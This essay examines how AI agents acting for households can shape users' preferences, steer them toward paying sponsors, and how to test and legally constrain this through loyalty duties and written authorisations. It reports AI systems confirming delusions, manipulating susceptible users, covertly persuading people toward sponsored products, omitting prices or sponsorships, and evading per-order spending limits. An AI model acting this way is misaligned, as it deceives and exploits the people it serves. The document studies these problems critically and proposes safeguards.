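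An assistant's influence can also reach people who never use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that using AI to write changes how readers perceive both the writer and the writer's opinions. If the user lets the agent draft her message to the other adult about the tariff, he may think her views are firmer than they are and defer to them.

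### Looking for influence in real conversations

Experiments like these use short, artificial tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely.

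Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were barely relevant, such as technical questions. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives the severe cases as follows.

| Kind of potential distortion | What counted as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
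| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. At the rate for beliefs alone, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with about 1% for business and finance. Most tariff advice probably carries a risk closer to the lower figure, but a household agent that also drafts messages to relatives will sometimes deal with relationships, where the risk is higher.

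More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test of agreement, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as exact measurements, which is also how Sharma and colleagues present them.

They also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had acted on a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some people had sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later said that the words hadn't been their own.

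The search found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably changed. This is weak evidence that no user's judgements changed, because the method depends on users noticing the problem and returning to the same conversation to say so, and a user who has come to share the AI's values sees no problem to report.

Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it was still above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

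More fundamentally, a transcript is limited as evidence of influence because it doesn't show what the user would have thought without the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also could not follow one person from one conversation to the next. The household's user might start a conversation already wanting a fixed tariff because of something the agent told her a month earlier. A reviewer who read only the later conversation would conclude that the agent had followed her wishes.

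The users in these conversations were also rarely passive. They asked what to do, requested complete scripts and usually accepted them. A provider therefore can't rule out influence by showing that its agent only answers what people ask. It can still use transcripts to choose what to test in an experiment, such as the kinds of request in which users most often hand over a judgement.

### Agents that speak for people in group decisions

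The household's two adults could each have an agent, and the two agents could agree on a tariff. Researchers have begun to test similar arrangements for public debates. These arrangements make it harder to tell whether the agent is following the user or the user is following the agent, because the user is absent while the agent speaks for her.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file, which serves as its memory. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins one if it judges that its memory contains enough about the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a joint statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals. A voting rule then picks the winner by comparing the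 proposals in pairs.

The user can correct the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the site recalculates the result. Once a week it emails her about whichever of her agent's actions a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A provider that treats silence as approval would count any who never looked as approving.

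The agents may not have captured their users' views so well. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike, averaging 0.745, than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, which averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words.

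Agents with more stored information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. But the pattern resembles the uniformity in Fell's study, and in both cases the agent may be using the model's defaults where it lacks information about the user.

When a user revises an opinion on the site, the revision doesn't show whether the agent misrepresented her or she changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her which it was. The household's agent could do the same whenever the user corrects her profile, and should store the old entry with the new one. Her answer would help, but the writing experiments suggest that many people who have changed their minds under an assistant's influence don't know it.

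*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's own views moved. 746 Americans divided a budget between four AI policy priorities before and after each of three procedures. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the "pluralistic agents" procedure, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

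Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Sending an agent therefore did little to keep people's preferences stable. Participants who sent an agent still gave an interview, and they may have learned from it or from the result.

However, not all of the 13.9 points can be attributed to the agents. People's answers to such questions would probably have varied anyway, and the experiment had no control group that filled in the budget twice with nothing in between. The 1.5-point difference between the procedures is better evidence, because participants went through them in random order.

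Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. They found the first two about equally fair, and generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. As in Fell's study, participants' views had been changing during the process they were judging.

Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 debates in which language models played the people being represented. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative pulled the group's budget closer to their person's wishes. If two adults in a household each have an agent, the one with the pushier agent might therefore get their way more often, and the other might see the outcome as a fair compromise.

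### A test that separates learning from influence

To tell whether the agent adapted to the user or the user adapted to the agent, a tester needs to know what the user wanted before the agent could influence her, and what she would want now if it never had. The tester can record her earlier preferences, but has to estimate what she would want now by looking at other people the agent has not influenced.

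The test should start before the user's first conversation with the agent. The user states how much extra she would pay for a guaranteed price and chooses between several pairs of tariffs, on a form that the agent did not write and cannot read. The form should include "I have no firm view" as an answer, because moving from no view to a firm one is also a change. The tester records the agent's first estimates at the same time.

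Some users should fill in the form again a week later, still without having used the agent. If their answers typically vary by €10, a €10 change in one user's answer after using the agent is little evidence that the agent caused it. To test whether people stick to an opinion once they have stated it, a random part of each group can skip the first form. If those people end up further from the others' first answers than the others do, filling in the first form kept the others closer to their original opinions.

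The tester then randomly assigns users either to the agent or to a comparison group, which chooses from a plain list of the same tariffs. Suppose the share of people who prefer a fixed tariff rises from 50% to 57% in the agent's group and from 50% to 52% in the comparison group. News about energy prices may explain a 2-point rise in both groups, which leaves 5 points attributable to the agent.

An agent from another provider would be a poor substitute for the plain list. *IssueBench* (2025) tested language models with about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues and found that the models had very similar slants on most of the issues. If two agents favour fixed tariffs, comparing them will show no difference.

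After some months, the tester gives each user and her agent cases that neither has seen, such as a tariff with free electricity on Sundays. The user answers before she sees the agent's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows why the order matters. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases where the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% where it agreed. If the researchers had recorded only the final answers, the system would have seemed to match people's judgement much better than it did.

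The cases should include questions on which households disagree. If 80% of households would accept an offer, an agent that always accepts will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about its user. Only accuracy above that level shows that the agent has learned about that user in particular.

The tester can compare each side's new answers with the other side's old ones, using cases similar to those on the first form. If the agent's new answers match what the user wanted at the start, it has learned. If the user's new answers match what the agent assumed at the start, and the comparison group has not shifted in the same direction, she has probably followed the agent. A single user may fit the second pattern by chance, so the tester should check how often it occurs in the whole group.

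In the last step, the tester tells users about the influence and asks again. The household's user would see what she wrote on the first form, what the agent later told her about fixed tariffs, which offers it left out, and how much it influenced other users. She would then choose again, with enough time and the full list of tariffs. Similarly, readers in an experiment with sponsored books could choose again after disclosure.

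If she returns to her earlier choice, that is fairly good evidence that she doesn't endorse the change, although she could also be overreacting out of annoyance at the agent. If she keeps her new choice, she may endorse it, or the disclosure may have had as little effect as the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave after the writing task. Asking her for reasons that don't come from the agent's messages can help show which explanation is right. Whether the change is acceptable then depends on the standard the household has chosen, which the test can't provide.

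### How many people the test needs

Suppose half of all users would choose a fixed tariff without the agent, and the agent raises this to 55%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The tester also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

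p₁ is the share in the comparison group and p₂ is the share in the agent's group. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and 3,120 in total. Detecting a smaller shift requires far more people.

| Share choosing a fixed tariff, without and with the agent | People needed per group |
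|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 people per group, enough to detect the 10-point difference they found. A study of that size would usually miss a shift of less than about 9 points from a starting share of 50%.

The figures in the table apply when the tester compares only the final choices. Answers on a scale, such as the most a user would pay for a guarantee, provide more information, and so do the answers from the first form. A tester needs about 390 people per group to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations on such a scale. If people's first and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers cuts this to about 200.

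Influence on a small minority is harder to find. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If a tariff agent did this and won over all of those users, the overall share would rise by 2 points at most, and the tester would need at least 9,800 people per group. Looking separately at the users most likely to be susceptible would be more efficient, as long as the tester names them before seeing the results. Otherwise, a search through enough subgroups will turn up an effect by chance.

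A five-point shift means that about one user in twenty ends up with a different tariff, and the household's user can't tell by watching herself whether she is one of them. Alternating between weeks with the agent and weeks without it wouldn't help, because collecting 1,560 weekly choices of each kind would take 60 years, and the agent's influence would carry over into the weeks without it.

She can still notice a large change. If she wrote €30 on her form before she had the agent and now thinks €60 is reasonable, she knows her preference has changed, though not why. She can also give her own answer before opening the agent's recommendation, and note how often she switches. Frequent switching isn't necessarily bad, since the agent may have found a fee she overlooked, but it shows her which decisions to discuss with the other adult first.

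Finding smaller shifts falls to providers, auditors and researchers. A provider has enough users and can assign them at random, but it may not want to publish the result. An independent auditor could fix the questions, the group sizes and the analysis in advance, and receive the raw data. Outside researchers can recruit a few thousand people, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, but without the provider's help they can't easily study an agent that has acted for the same users for a year.

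A household comparing agents can ask each provider whether it has run such a test, on which version, and for how long. A provider that tested for only a week, or that recorded users' preferences only after they had started using the agent, has little evidence of how the agent influences those preferences over a year. A provider that reports only how often users accept the agent's recommendations has not tested whether the agent influences their preferences.

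## Keeping the provider's and sponsors' interests out of the agent's advice

An agent can change its users' preferences without anyone intending it, but a business may also pay for the change. If an energy supplier pays a commission to the provider of a household's agent, the provider earns more when the user chooses that supplier, whether or not the tariff suits her.

Some AI products already carry ads. In May 2025, Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

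### How a commercial interest enters the advice

A provider's interests can enter an agent's advice through training. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked language models to rank AI companies for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher on average than benchmark results justified. This small bias may come from the models' training text rather than from a decision to promote anything. A provider that rewarded an agent for completed sales during training would create a stronger bias, because the agent would learn to recommend whatever sells.

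A simpler way to steer the agent's advice is to write instructions that the user doesn't see. Companies normally add a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave, before the user's message. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. A line in the system prompt that tells the household's agent to prefer partner suppliers could therefore override the user's request for the cheapest tariff.

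The provider can also limit which suppliers the agent searches, or connect it to tools that carry advertising. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver such ads. The order of the list matters even when the list is complete. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that AI shopping agents look at more listings than people do but are least likely to inspect those in the middle. Letting the model reason for longer reduced this problem, so a provider that saves money by limiting reasoning may leave its users more exposed to a shop's ranking.

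Ranking and wording can reinforce each other. In a simulation by Affonso (2026), platforms chose the ranking and sellers wrote the product descriptions, and both learned to exploit known biases of AI shopping agents. Without any agreement between them, their combined strategies did consumers more than twice the harm they would have done independently.

Finally, the agent can describe the sponsor's tariff more warmly, preselect its two-year contract, or leave out a question, as in Li's test with headphones. These methods are hard to detect from outside. Travel sites have replaced ranked lists with agents that reduce a page of hotels to a sentence of advice, and the hotels pay different commissions. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) argues that nobody can currently measure whether, or how much, a particular one of these agents favours hotels that pay higher commissions.

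### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide the best evidence on how much paid persuasion can influence real people, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. After registering their predictions, they ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40.

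The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". The sponsored books therefore suited participants no better than the others on average, and someone who picked a book at random would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an agent that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and showed sponsored books first in a row of covers. In one chat condition, the agent described the books neutrally. In another, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Two further conditions kept that instruction. One added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in the other the researchers also told the agent to hide its intent.

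| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

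Instructing the models to persuade made a large difference, while moving from search to chat made little difference on its own. The five models did not differ significantly. A household deciding whether to trust an agent should therefore ask what instructions the provider has given it, since the chat window does not show them.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most scored zero, because only 22.3% noticed any bias in the persuasion condition and 14.6% when the agent hid its intent. Those who noticed bias usually identified the right books, with an accuracy of 80.1% and 68.0% respectively.

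The agents rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, tied them to what the participant had said, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. They also attached warnings to rival books or described them flatly, which predicted people's choices better than the praise did. This is only a correlation, because the agents chose their tactics to fit each conversation, but it suggests that a reviewer can check the household's agent by comparing how many words and caveats it gives each tariff.

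The label and warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels have no effect, because the published margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also between groups from different experiments, run a few weeks apart. But even a fall of 12 points would leave about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, far above the 20% expected by chance.

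Participants in all the chat conditions were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but no more confident that the book suited them. A provider that looked only at satisfaction would have rated the agent that steered three in five users to a sponsor above search.

### Why people kept the books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

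Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents produced genuine conviction, and they may be right. A reader who hears an enthusiastic account of a novel can come to want it, and may still want it after learning that someone paid for the enthusiasm. Judged by her later preferences, she got what she wanted.

However, about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so the test is weak evidence of how much most people wanted the book they chose. It also compared the book only with cash. Someone might prefer the sponsored novel to $1 but prefer the novel she would have found without the agent to both. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books of the past two decades, so many of the alternatives were probably good enough to keep too.

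The test might also have missed a moderate loss of value. Compared with the neutral chat, persuasion moved about 34% of participants to a sponsored book. Suppose only 25% of the people it moved would keep their book, compared with 35% of everyone else. The overall share who would keep their book would then fall by 3.4 points. By the formula used earlier for tariff tests, detecting that fall would take about 2,900 people per group, but each group had about 400.

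A more informative experiment would let people choose again from the whole catalogue after the disclosure. If they switched to other books, the agent had probably steered them against their considered preferences. If they kept the sponsored ones, we would have more reason to treat the new preference as their own, though they might have kept them only because they were tired of choosing.

The results may differ for the household's electricity. A tariff costs more than a book and commits the user for longer, which could make her more careful. But the household's agent has months to gain her trust, and a real supplier could target the people most likely to accept its offers.

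### How models treat a conflict of interest

In the book experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade. Other experiments test what models do when a company's instructions merely encourage them to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to choose between a sponsor's flight and an otherwise comparable one that cost nearly half as much. 18 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Newer models have since replaced both.

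The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose occupation clues suggested they were well-off (64.1% of the time) than to those whose clues suggested they were disadvantaged (48.6%). Overpaying hurts wealthier users less, but they still don't benefit from it.

To find out what the models responded to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission between 1%, 10% and 20%. They described the probability of a sponsored recommendation with the formula

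P = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model with a high α tends to favour the sponsor regardless of the user's loss or the company's gain. A high β means that it gives more weight to the user's loss, and a high γ that it gives more weight to the company's gain. For a $200 flight and a $400 sponsored one, the middle fraction is −0.2 for a user with $1,000 and −0.002 for a user with $100,000.

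Most models strongly tended to favour the sponsor and gave some weight to the user's loss, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Capping commissions by law might therefore do little to change the advice if providers could still tell their agents to favour sponsors. The models may also have favoured the sponsor so strongly that any effect of a higher commission was hard to detect.

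Telling a model to serve only the customer helped in many cases but not all. With that instruction added, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in most cases recommended the sponsored flight more often, sometimes in over 90% of trials. A provider therefore has to test whether the instruction works on the model it uses.

In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases and the sponsorship in 65%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, so a fact-check would have passed many of these answers.

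The user can reduce sponsored recommendations herself by asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, adding a short request of this kind from the user. The most effective version of the request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models. The household's user could ask for a table of prices, exit fees and contract lengths before she reads any recommendation. The table helps less if the agent searched only partner suppliers, and it doesn't help if the agent buys without showing her anything.

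Labels may affect agents more than they affect people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products tagged "sponsored" and to favour those the store endorsed. These agents were shopping for a customer, whereas the company in Wu and colleagues' test had its own interest in the sale. Wadi and Ma (2026) study this difference directly in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* by varying whom the model works for, and they conclude that the assigned role biases the model towards sponsors.

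### Telling users who pays

Disclosure is the least intrusive remedy, and American rules already require some of it. In its guidelines, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, tells advertisers to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should apply to agents in theory, but say it is unclear how the FTC will enforce them when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement.

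They also argue that disclosure won't be enough, because it works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who can go elsewhere. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that the same suggestion may be either help or paid steering. If the agent recommends the sponsor's fixed tariff after a winter of high bills, a label can disclose that the supplier pays commission, but not whether the agent would have recommended the tariff without it.

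Better disclosure would show whether sponsorship changed a recommendation. The provider could run the recommendation again without any sponsor information and tell the user if the result changed. It could also give an auditor its system prompts and a list of commissions. Most users would have little use for these, but the auditor could use them to repeat the comparison for thousands of households.

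Separating the roles of adviser and seller goes further. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant comparing brands for a buyer should not also earn commission for a merchant. A merchant that wants to sell through AI should run its own agent, with a clearly disclosed commercial role and access to accurate product information. A report by Sally Hubbard, described in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, gives policymakers a similar choice between requiring agents to work for users and ensuring that users know when an agent works for a corporation.

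With separate roles, the household's agent would collect offers from the suppliers' sales agents, but it would still need to be sceptical. In the simulated markets of *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), competing platforms gave a user's agent selectively positive accounts of what they offered. They did so less when the agent kept track of the user's feedback, which suggests that the household's agent should remember which suppliers kept their promises.

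### A duty of loyalty

Agency law requires more than disclosure from a human agent. It treats the relationship as fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal the full $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal gets exactly what they ordered at the agreed price.

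The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that looks for an item under $500, finds it at $425 and $450, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within her limit and may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but the AI agent seems to have done well by the usual standards for training language models, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

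Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user except where this would break the law. They apply this even when the disloyalty is well meant. An agent that pays more for a record player because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty has put its training ahead of the user's interest. The user might approve of the choice, but she should make it herself.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on developers and deployers, since the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. They doubt that existing law would impose the duty, because agency law requires a principal to directly control the agent's actions. They think legislators have to make the duty binding, using agency law to define what it requires. They propose four obligations, which would apply to the household as follows.

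| Obligation on the provider | In the household | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could affect the advice | The agent names the suppliers that pay commission | Persuasion may work despite the disclosure |
| Avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests | The agent may not hide a cheaper, equally good tariff | Tariffs may differ in ways that only the user's tastes can settle |
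| Use data only to carry out instructions, unless the user consents to more | Suppliers may not use her worries about last winter's bill to target her | She may consent without much thought |
| Get consent before high-stakes actions | The agent asks before it changes the contract | The agent's framing may have produced her consent |

The duty would cover only what the user delegates. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from a 1974 American pension law, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would begin with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so a household's electricity agent might not be covered at first. They would also have regulators enforce the duty, because users rarely notice this kind of steering and each loses little.

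The closest thing to such a rule in the US Congress is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026. It would forbid an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense. Providers would also register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that meet basic privacy and security standards. In August 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft with an uncertain future in the Senate.

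The draft's ban depends on what counts as harm to the user. The $25 in Riedl and Desai's example is easy to count. But if an agent persuades the user that a guaranteed price is worth €60 a year to her and then sells her a guarantee for €60, the provider can argue that she lost nothing.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

Legal scholars debated a similar question before AI agents existed. Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries" with duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019).

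They objected that directors of an American corporation already owe duties to its shareholders. If keeping users on a site longer raises profits but harms the users, the directors cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders. Balkin replied that duties to shareholders never allow a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that hospitals and financial firms already handle both kinds of duty, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders.

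Khan and Pozen's argument about business models is harder to answer. A doctor may face a conflict of interest over a particular treatment, but a company that lives on targeted advertising has one in nearly every interaction with its users. A duty strict enough to prevent this conflict would rule out the business, while a duty loose enough to allow it would prohibit only extreme abuses. This objection applies fully to an agent funded by commissions but is weaker for one funded by subscriptions, because the provider can then afford to recommend whichever tariff is best.

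They also considered the duty too vague to guide companies or courts. For agents, this is true of only some tasks. A court can tell whether an agent hid a cheaper offer for the same item, but would struggle to say whether the agent was loyal when it encouraged a user to prefer price certainty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if companies understand their agents too poorly to ensure good faith towards users, that is a reason not to release them. This answers the excuse that the technology is too complex, but it doesn't settle what good faith would require when the user's wishes are changing.

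They worried more broadly that a fiduciary label would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract from measures to limit their power. Balkin thought the duty was compatible with competition and privacy law. For an AI agent, the risk seems real if a provider can market itself as a fiduciary while controlling the agent, the shop and the advertising.

### Agents that don't belong to a platform

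Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose changing who controls the agent. A platform agent belongs to a company that sits between users and sellers and profits from both. An agent advocate represents only the user and runs on her own device or in a private cloud, where she can see and control what it does. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform agents to dominate by default because the large companies already have the users, the data and the money.

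They also expect platform agents to shape what people want. Such an agent would decide what the user reads and could express approval or disapproval of her tastes while knowing her as well as a close friend does.

To be practical, agent advocates would need public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They would also need shared technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. An advocate is of little help if it can't use the shops where its user buys things. Amazon's block on Muse illustrates the problem, although Muse belongs to Meta and is hardly an agent advocate.

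Kapoor and colleagues concede that many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient, that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal, and that a company offering an advocate may later turn it into a platform agent. They argue that even a partial shift towards advocates would reduce the harm.

Ad blockers show how such a change can happen. According to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, volunteers maintained public lists of ads to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy a list and change it. In 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus began to let "acceptable" ads through by default and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Google later redesigned Chrome's interface for extensions, citing security and speed. Extensions now had to declare their rules in advance and could use only a limited number, though Google banned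 no ad blocker. Firefox kept the older interface, so users who wanted the full tool could still switch browsers.

Gamba and colleagues conclude from this and three similar histories that users need influence over the infrastructure an agent runs on, the data it can access and the objective it optimises for. In the household, the infrastructure determines whether the agent can open an independent comparison site. Influence over the data lets the user read and correct her profile and take it to another provider. Influence over the objective lets her tell the agent to minimise yearly cost and check that it isn't maximising completed contracts.

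Individual settings may not be enough, because companies decide together what any agent can do. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, but user organisations have no formal place there. This can lead to what happened with spam filters, which became much better at keeping inboxes clean while people lost organised ways to challenge how the filters worked. A household could similarly get better tariffs each year but have less say over how its agent finds them.

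### Whether loyalty prevents preference shaping

A duty of loyalty removes one strong reason for a provider to shape a user's preferences. If the provider is barred from profiting from the user's choice of supplier, it gains nothing by making her prefer a particular supplier's fixed tariff. But it still profits when she renews her subscription, so it has a reason to flatter her or lower her standards. An agent advocate sold by subscription has the same problem, and it may also fall back on the defaults built into its model about what people should want.

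Loyalty to the user's interests can even encourage an agent to shape her preferences. An agent with no sponsors might calculate, perhaps correctly, that the user would worry less with a guaranteed price. If its duty is to maximise her benefit, it seems to have a reason to keep praising price certainty until she agrees. This is the same problem as the trustee's, except that here a legal duty supports the trustee's approach.

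Human fiduciaries face limits on how they may pursue a client's interests. A doctor who is sure an operation is best must still explain the alternatives and accept a refusal. A lawyer may think a settlement foolish, but the client decides whether to accept it. A duty of loyalty for agents would need similar limits, including the household's rule that the agent may change the user's tastes only if she has asked it to.

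A court applying the duty also needs a baseline, which should be the preferences the user recorded before using the agent. Suppose a supplier paid for the campaign that turned her from variable tariffs to fixed ones. A court that looks only at what she wants now will find that recommending a fixed tariff served her, but with the baseline it can see that she preferred variable tariffs before the campaign. The provider should then have to show that she asked for the influence or changed her mind for reasons of her own.

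The household can apply some of this without legislation. It can prefer an agent whose provider takes no commission on tariffs and says so in its contract, ask for the comparison table before the recommendation, and look up the cheapest similar offer on a site the agent didn't choose. If the agent recommends something more expensive, the two adults can ask it what the extra money buys and consider whether they had wanted that before the agent mentioned it.

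## Writing an authorisation the agent can be held to

A household that has found an agent whose provider takes no commission still has to decide what the agent may do. A written authorisation limits the agent and lets anyone who later reviews an action check it against those limits. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, argues that without explicit limits on what an agent may do, an organisation cannot recognise a breach or work out who caused it. If a household's only instruction is "buy what we need", it has little ground for objecting when the agent buys a €300 coffee machine.

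### What the authorisation should contain

The household could start with the following terms.

| Part | Groceries | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The user | Both adults |
| Task | Reorder goods on a written list | Compare tariffs and recommend up to three |
| Resources | One supermarket account, one payment card | Last year's meter readings |
| Evidence | The shop's current prices | Suppliers' price sheets from the same day |
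| Amount | €120 a week in total | No power to sign or pay |
| Time | Six months | Until a month before the contract ends |
| Passing work on | Not allowed | To one comparison agent, which may not pass it on |
| Withdrawal | Either adult, at any time | Either adult, at any time |

The user can only hand over powers she has. If both adults are parties to the electricity contract, her consent alone should not be enough to change it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) use the term "group delegation" for a grant that needs several people's approval.

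The grocery limit is weekly because a limit per order is easy to get around. With a limit of €100 per order, an agent could spend €270 in three orders of €90. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes the general point that an institution may allow each step on its own but forbid the combination. For example, a company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

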